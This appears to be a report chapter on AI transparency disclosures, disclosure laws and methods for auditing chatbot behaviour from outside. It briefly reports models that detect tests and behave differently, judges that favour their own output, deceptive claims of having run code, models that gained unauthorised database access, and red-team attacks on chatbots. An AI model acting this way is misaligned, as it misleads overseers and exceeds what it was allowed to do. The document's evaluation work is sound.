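Facts about training data can also help an assessor decide what to test. Raman and colleagues give the example of models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. These models are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients are overrepresented in the training data. A description of the data that included skin tone would give an assessor good reason to measure the error rate for darker skin, though nobody could calculate that rate from the description. Design documents are therefore more useful for deciding what to test, and for judging the results against what the developer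 promised, than for predicting replies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index", by Wan and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and is the third edition of an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator, for example, is whether the company has disclosed the default system prompt for at least one of the channels where it offers the model.

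The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public material. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Each company could then contest its result or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The averages for individual topics varied almost as widely.

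| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, subjects) | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model and with what benefits | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour, including the system prompt | 67% |
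| Rules for users | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies disclosed most about the rules they had written and least about the data they had used and how people used the finished model. Poor information about use especially hinders outside testers, who have to guess which questions are typical if they do not know what customers ask.

A score in the index measures how much a company has disclosed, not whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks certain information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored well on usage although they said they lacked key information about how their customers used the models.

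The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but these figures are not strictly comparable. For 2025, the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also assessed a different group of companies. Part of the rise in 2024 came from another change of method, because companies submitted reports for the first time that year.

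Some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies' scores also fell by very different amounts under the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. Business customers may also have some influence, since they take on part of a model's risk when they build on it and have more reason than consumers to ask about its data. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

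Developers who release a model's weights for anyone to download do not always disclose how they made it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their flagship models this way and scored in the bottom half for transparency. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

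### The AI Agent Index

Developers disclose even less about tool-using agents. For the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other universities documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 per cent of developers had responded by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

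The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that four agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results and that there was no evidence of third-party testing for 23 agents. These counts cover only what the researchers could find, so some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

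A model card for a model that only writes text gives little idea of what will happen when the same model can open web pages and fill in forms, though a developer might say the card already covers the agent. Many of the agents also act with little supervision. The AI Agent Index places browser agents on the two highest of its five levels of autonomy, where users have limited opportunity to intervene once a task has started.

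### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation about each model's design, training and testing, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give businesses that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content, for which the AI Office has issued a template. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaching them followed a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

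Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet the duties. A company can sign it or show compliance by other means. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Stanford index had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed in part, and Meta was among the five that had not signed.

Most of this information never reaches the public. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation, because the Act provides no basis for requiring it. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the Code, think it had little effect on the amount of disclosure measured in their 2025 index. They did find an effect on the content, since Google's latest safety framework included harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the Code. They expect the compulsory training summary to improve the index's weakest area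 in later editions.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

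A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by publishing this information in a system card.

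Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer sets risk thresholds, uses third parties, protects its model weights and manages risks from its internal use of its models.

The law's main innovation is to require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that ignored its voluntary promises used to risk mostly bad publicity, but it can now face a civil penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

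SB 53 has a narrow scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A pharmacy chatbot that gave many parents the wrong dose would fall outside the definition. Changing the chatbot's system prompt would probably not require a new transparency report, because the duty concerns modifications to the model.

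New York followed California's SB 53 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to the California law. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Both states also require reports of serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among states on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

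### Trust but verify

The reasoning for letting companies write the rules that bind them comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles are based on the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, develops this reasoning into a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws.

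Governments face what has been called an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may commit them to ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI companies have much of the expertise to manage the risks, so the law lets them design their own practices. In return, they must disclose those practices and the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later.

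Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the danger is no longer hypothetical. In the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

The argument depends on someone checking the claims, and SB 53 is weak on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report violations, and its ban on false statements gives companies a reason to be careful. But these measures help mainly after someone has noticed a problem, and an outsider who reads only the published framework may have no reason to suspect one.

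Singer, Bateman and colleagues accept much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also treat how detailed a framework should be as an open question for the state. The level of detail may matter as much as verification, because a promise only to "take appropriate measures" is hard to break. Some contributors have ties to the companies and agencies concerned. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives developers' reports under the law.

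### Training data, trade secrets and free speech

California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, applies much more widely than SB 53. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022, whatever the size of the developer. It has a few exemptions, such as for aircraft and certain defence systems. A company also counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a model, which can include fine-tuning. The pharmacy chain could therefore have to publish a training data summary if it fine-tuned its chatbot's model for customers in California.

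Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law sets no penalties, but the state can probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

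The first summaries are not very informative. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic (computer-generated) data, and xAI also named broad groups. An illustrator checking whether xAI had trained its Grok chatbot on one of her drawings might find a type of source and a range of dates, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

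Readers also cannot easily tell whether a summary is complete. This can be difficult even in court. In a copyright case against Meta, the company had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge expressed doubt but did not find that Meta had left anything out. Unlike readers of a summary, though, the plaintiffs had a judge who could press for an answer.

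xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. On this view, forcing xAI to reveal them amounts to taking its property without compensation. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak about how it builds Grok.

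California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like other disclosures the state requires of businesses, and that they help people compare systems and anticipate biases. Its lawyers say that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* makes a free-speech argument for the law. The institute, which litigates for freedom of expression, wants governments to have substantial leeway to make companies disclose accurate and useful information about commercial products, because otherwise the companies decide what the public learns about them.

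Much of the First Amendment dispute is about how strictly the courts should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which has weaker protection, and refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending.

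California's best defence of the law is that a developer can comply by naming broad categories of data, as OpenAI and xAI did. If so, the law poses little threat to trade secrets, but the disclosures are also of little use to an assessor. Requiring the names and proportions of individual datasets would be far more useful, but it would also make xAI's objection much stronger.

Security is the other common reason for withholding information, and sometimes a good one. A detailed account of a filter could help someone evade it. But Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies had described how they protect their model weights from theft, at a level of detail the researchers thought did little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM went further and earned every point for disclosing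 its data and computing power. This shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, although a frontier developer with closer rivals may have more to lose.

Lawmakers can also have developers give sensitive details to a regulator instead of the public. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from their published documents. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The technical documentation that the EU requires also goes to officials.

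A regulator with the full documents can question a company about details that its rivals must not see. But the regulator needs staff who can understand the answers, and outside researchers cannot check its conclusions. Confidential disclosure also does not inform people who need the information themselves. The illustrator would still not know whether xAI had used her drawing, and the pharmacy's customers would still not know whether deleting an allergy from the chatbot's memory had removed it from the training data.

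## Testing behaviour from outside

An assessor can question a company's chatbot and count the bad answers without seeing any of the company's confidential documents. This takes only black-box access, which every customer has. The assessor writes down the rule to test, chooses inputs, runs each input several times, judges the outputs and reports a rate. The choices made at each step can change the rate even if the chatbot stays the same.

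### From a rule to a rate

The pharmacy chain promised that its chatbot would never recommend a dose for a child under two, but two markers could apply this rule differently. Suppose a parent asks about a ten-month-old and the chatbot replies, "Many parents follow the dose on the packet, but ask your pharmacist first." One marker might count this as recommending a dose and the other as referring the parent to a pharmacist. Broader rules leave more room for disagreement. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) point out that "deception" might mean stating a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. ASSERT, Microsoft software that runs behavioural audits from a written specification, has a language model draft the definition, which researchers then edit. Some models drafted quite narrow definitions of deception, so an assessor who accepted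 the first draft could miss whole types of failure.

The choice of inputs limits which failures can appear. If every test question states the child's age in months, auditors cannot find out what happens when a parent writes only "my little one". A random sample of real customers' questions would be ideal, but outsiders rarely have one. Instead, they usually build a grid that pairs each behaviour they are looking for with different situations, and write a few questions for each combination. A grid covers unusual cases well, but the failure rate it produces does not estimate how often ordinary customers get a bad reply. Questions from public tests have a different weakness, since the model may have been trained on them. Models can also detect some tests and respond differently to them, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

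Because the software draws tokens at random, the assessor should send each question several times, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. Repetition can reveal a failure that occurs one time in five, which a single run would probably miss. Rarer failures require more runs. The provider may also change the system during the audit. If the assessor asks all the direct questions in the first week and all the roundabout ones in the second, an update between them could look like an effect of the wording. Asking the questions in random order avoids this.

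Five runs of 500 questions produce 2,500 replies, which would take a pharmacist many hours to mark. Large audits therefore often use another model as the judge. Model judges are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, sometimes favour their own output and may mark the same reply differently the second time. The assessor can have the pharmacist mark a sample and check how often the model's marks match.

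The assessor must also decide whether to include refusals in the total when calculating the failure rate. Suppose the chatbot declines to answer 100 of 500 questions and breaks the rule in six of its other replies. The failure rate is 1.2 per cent if the total includes refusals and 1.5 per cent if it does not. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone which total the assessor used, so the report should also give the counts, the questions, the dates, the product tested and the judge.

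### How far the method moves the rate

Fogliato and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by auditing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. They left intention out of their definition because a transcript cannot show what a model intended. A reply counted as deceptive if it contained an important claim that conflicted with the facts supplied for the test, or expressed more certainty than those facts supported. For example, "I ran the code and the tests passed" would count if the transcript showed no code running.

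The judge marked each conversation against ten criteria. Six described forbidden behaviour, such as inventing a source or giving in to pressure from the user, and four described behaviour that some situations require, such as admitting uncertainty. A conversation passed only if it contained no forbidden behaviour and all the behaviour its situation required.

The researchers combined each of the six forbidden behaviours with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for something official. They used five scenarios for each combination, 120 in total. xAI's Grok-4.3 played the user in six-turn conversations, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts of its own conversations. By this method, 82 per cent of the conversations passed.

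The researchers first repeated the audit unchanged to see how much the result varied by chance. Five new rounds of judging on the same transcripts gave pass rates of 81 to 83 per cent. Three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios gave 82 to 87 per cent. The researchers then varied one choice at a time.

| Choice | Pass rate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Situation in the conversation | 77% when the user states something false, 87% when the user asks for something official |
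| Model playing the user | 82% with Grok-4.3, above 90% with GPT-5.5 |
| Model judging the transcripts | 80% with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 82% with GPT-5.5, 95% with Grok-4.3 |
| Evidence the judge needs before failing a conversation | about 80% if any plausible evidence is enough, above 90% if the evidence must be unambiguous |

The higher rate with GPT-5.5 as the user may mean that the system behaved better in those conversations, or that the simulated user gave it fewer opportunities to deceive.

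Two judges can also report nearly the same failure rate while failing different conversations. Of the 120 transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed 10, and only one of them failed another 26. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal errors of fact. When the researchers asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones, each judge passed 84 per cent of the conversations, but they still disagreed about 20.

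Fogliato and colleagues ran the same scenarios on three systems and had all three models judge every transcript. The choice of judge changed which system looked best.

| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and last when Grok-4.3 was. Using the same transcripts, GPT-5.5 found that Opus 4.7 had failed 43 conversations, while Opus 4.7 found that it had failed four. Judges favouring themselves may explain part of this, but Grok-4.3 was lenient with every system and ranked Opus 4.7 above itself. The researchers compared the judges with one another rather than with human markers, so the results show how much the judges disagree but not which was right.

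The effect of the method varied by subject. In a similar audit of how a system responds to people in crisis, the rates for the worst-case style of conversation and a natural mixture differed by more than 30 percentage points. In an audit of whether a system guesses sensitive personal attributes, none of the changes to the method moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

According to Fogliato and colleagues, a difference between two systems should probably not decide a release if it is smaller than the shift in results that reasonable changes of method produce. A chatbot ranking based on one judge's verdicts does not meet this standard, because nobody knows the size of that shift until someone tries a second judge.

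### The app and the API

Many outsiders test a model through the API because a short program can send thousands of questions and save the replies. Most people instead use the app, which adds its own instructions and filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's web interface with OpenAI's API using GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who had not logged in.

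The researchers took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a public test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a public test of several kinds of safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers put every question to both the app and the API, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. They collected 4,812 replies within one week.

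| Test | Web search | Accuracy in the app | Accuracy through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 80.6% |

Only the differences on SafetyBench were statistically significant. Without search, the API was slightly more accurate than the app. Turning on search lowered accuracy everywhere, and it lowered the API's SafetyBench score below the app's. An auditor's conclusion about which was more accurate on SafetyBench would therefore have depended on whether search was on.

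Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. Depending on the condition, between 6 and 21 per cent of questions received different answers across three identical runs. An app reply and an API reply to the same question disagreed more often than two app replies or two API replies did, so chance alone does not explain the gap. With search on, only about 4 per cent of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the app's and the API's answers. Some of this difference may also be due to chance, since repeating a search can lead to different pages. The app nearly always explained its answer, whereas 39 per cent of the API's SafetyBench replies without search gave only the chosen option.

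The model refused to answer only six times, on four questions, and three of those questions were each refused in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get round it by asking again. Six refusals of multiple-choice questions are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but they show that one run cannot establish whether a refusal is reliable.

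For tests like these, an API audit gives a reasonable estimate of the app's average accuracy, since the two never differed by more than 4 points. It is much weaker evidence about which sources the app will cite or how it will explain an answer. An auditor making claims about a consumer product should run at least part of the test in that product. The researchers studied one family of models. They used ChatGPT without logging in, so their results do not include the effects of a customer's saved memories and settings.

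### Audits of agents

Memories are difficult to study in a commercial product because outsiders usually cannot see exactly what the software has saved or when it uses those memories. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoids this problem by running models in open-source software that the researcher controls. Hagar's framework, TRACE, lets a researcher change one part of an agent's surroundings, such as its instructions, tools or memories, while keeping everything else the same. TRACE also logs each request to the model and each use of a tool, so researchers can check whether an agent did something unacceptable before reaching an acceptable final answer.

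Hagar used TRACE to find out whether memories about a user change the sources an agent cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the memory changed between conditions, and it was never longer than two sentences. One control condition had no memory, and another told the agent that the user kept a houseplant on the desk. Each model answered each question ten times in each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

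Naming a publisher the user liked raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the memory described the user as a Republican, the citations shifted to the right by about as much as if one left-leaning source had been replaced with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Describing the user as a Democrat had no clear effect, possibly because the models' citations already leaned left. Mentioning a houseplant made no detectable difference.

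Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such an article in 24 per cent of answers without the memory and 54 per cent with it. OpenAI's models never cited one. An answer may cite an article to contradict it, so the figures measure exposure to the article rather than agreement with it.

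This kind of audit measures the effect of a change without requiring anyone to decide which sources a correct answer would cite. Its weakness is realism, because TRACE does not reproduce the ChatGPT or Claude apps, where the same memory might have a larger or smaller effect. Encarnación and colleagues tested the real product but could not see inside it. An auditor who found an odd pattern in the product could use a framework like TRACE to look for the cause.

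### Sharing the work between people and AI

Hagar needed only five questions because the experiment varied the memories. An auditor looking for unknown failures needs far more questions, and people run out of ideas. Devising harmful requests can also be distressing. Fully automated testing avoids both problems, but a model may miss dangers obvious to someone who knows the subject. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a division of labour for audits of shopping chatbots in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*.

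In their system, one AI agent suggests questions, such as which supplements a mother who cannot afford her medication could take to manage her blood sugar. The human auditor chooses or rewrites a question, reads the chatbot's reply and decides whether to continue. Another agent then marks possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafts a report. The auditor has the final say on both. A fourth agent groups the finished reports so that the company's staff can look for patterns.

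Seventy-one people carried out audits with and without this help. With it, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. The auditors were trying to make the chatbot fail, so neither figure estimates how often it fails ordinary shoppers.

The AI's suggestions also influenced what the auditors tried next, sometimes narrowing it, and the auditors often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes. Human sign-off adds little assurance if the person rarely disagrees with the AI. Auditors could instead record their own verdict before they see the AI's. The agents and the shopping chatbot also all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

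Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know how much of the system the audit had covered, and they wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also expected someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

One of the largest public audits relied on human judges throughout. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* lists Radio France, Czech Radio and the American network NPR among the participants.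 Journalists from the participating broadcasters marked more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main categories:

- 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.
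- 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

An answer could have both kinds of problem. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the share of answers with some problem rises to 81 per cent if minor faults are included. Gemini did worst, mainly because of poor sourcing. It had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. The results showed some improvement on a similar BBC test earlier in 2025.

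DW, the German broadcaster that took part in the study, says in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that AI assistants misrepresent the news in 45 per cent of cases. This overstates the result, because an answer could count towards the 45 per cent for failing to name its source even if all its facts were right. The 20 per cent figure for inaccuracy is closer to what most readers would understand by misrepresentation, and it is still high for a product that people consult about current events.

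The audit's strengths are its professional judges and the number of languages it covered. But the broadcasters have a stake in the result, since AI assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. The EBU also campaigns on the subject, and in July it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) describes. The article still cited the 2025 figures, although the companies had released newer models by then.

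A more recent audit had more favourable results. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

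The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can pass NPR's test by rejecting a false premise and still fail the EBU's by attributing a fact to the wrong newspaper. The chatbots may also have improved in the year between the audits, but comparing two different tests cannot show whether they did.

### Repeating the same test

An auditor has to repeat the same test to measure how a product changes. Encarnación and colleagues note that providers update their products between official versions without telling the public. Outsiders can detect some of these updates by sending a fixed set of questions on a schedule.

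Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, checking, among other things, whether each chatbot gave materially the same answer over time. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

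The correct answer to a news or policy question may change during the test. The auditors then have to update the marking scheme without changing the question.

An outsider could monitor the pharmacy chatbot by sending it the same 500 questions every Monday. The first few weeks would show how much the pass rate normally varies. In Fogliato and colleagues' audit, repeating an unchanged test gave pass rates between 82 and 87 per cent, so a later result of 70 would have strongly suggested an update, but 85 would not. The auditor should also compare answers question by question, because the pass rate can stay steady even when many answers change.

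If a model judges the replies, its provider may update it too. The auditor can check for this by keeping old transcripts and having the judge mark them again. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual variation, the judge has probably changed. A provider might also train a later model on the test questions, especially if the auditor has published them, so it is sensible to keep some secret and compare results on the secret and published questions.

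This kind of monitoring can show that something changed and roughly when, but not why. The cause may even lie outside the product, in the websites the chatbot searches.

### Cost, permission and safe harbour

Encarnación and colleagues write that many researchers cannot afford large API audits. Testing the app costs less in fees but needs more engineering. Their program opened automated browser sessions, sent the traffic through changing network addresses and paused between questions to avoid overloading the service. They want developers or governments to provide a stable facility where outsiders can test both apps and APIs. Without one, they expect researchers to keep measuring whatever is easiest to access.

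A company's terms of service may also forbid what a tester needs to do. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have prohibited automated extraction of output and attempts to bypass safeguards. A company that detects such activity can close the tester's account, as Midjourney did to the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. The possibility of a ban may discourage other researchers from starting tests.

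In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Under the legal safe harbour, an AI company would make the same promise to researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also not suspend those researchers' accounts. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

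A company might object that anyone caught misusing its model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could review applicants in advance, and that suspended researchers should have a fair way to appeal. Neither protection would cover someone who ignored the disclosure rules or caused harm. The objection is stronger for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where even a well-meant test may produce text that nobody should publish.

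Companies have granted part of this. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft of their proposal, extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research, although the exact scope remained unclear. OpenAI has also offered researchers API credits, and Anthropic has paid outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. These programmes help with cost and some legal risks, but the company still decides who qualifies, so a researcher whose findings embarrass it needs it to agree that the work was done in good faith.

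## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

An auditor with permission to test and money for 1,000 questions can still miss a dangerous failure. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot recommends a harmful dose in one out of every 10,000 replies. Nobody can predict which customers will get those replies, but the failure rate is enough to calculate how likely a test is to find one.

### The chance of seeing a failure

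If the failure rate is p, a single reply is good with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n replies are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool fails on average once in 10,000 outputs, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests.

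Public test sets are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur calculated how often a model would pass tests of various sizes without a failure.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
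| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

### What a clean result shows

In practice the auditor doesn't know the failure rate and has to reason backwards from the result. Suppose n tests produce no failures. A high failure rate would make this unlikely, so the auditor looks for the rate at which the probability of a clean result falls to 5 per cent:

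(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a series of tests produces no failures, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about three divided by the number of tests. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such test runs. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 replies. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day, or it might never fail, and the auditor cannot tell which from these tests.

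Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time as from one that fails 1 per cent of the time, so it is good evidence for the safer model. If the two rates are 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

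Tests that find no failures also do little to help compare two versions of a model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of each version typically produced no failures. The rule of three puts both failure rates below 0.15 per cent, but this does not show whether fine-tuning made the failure rarer.

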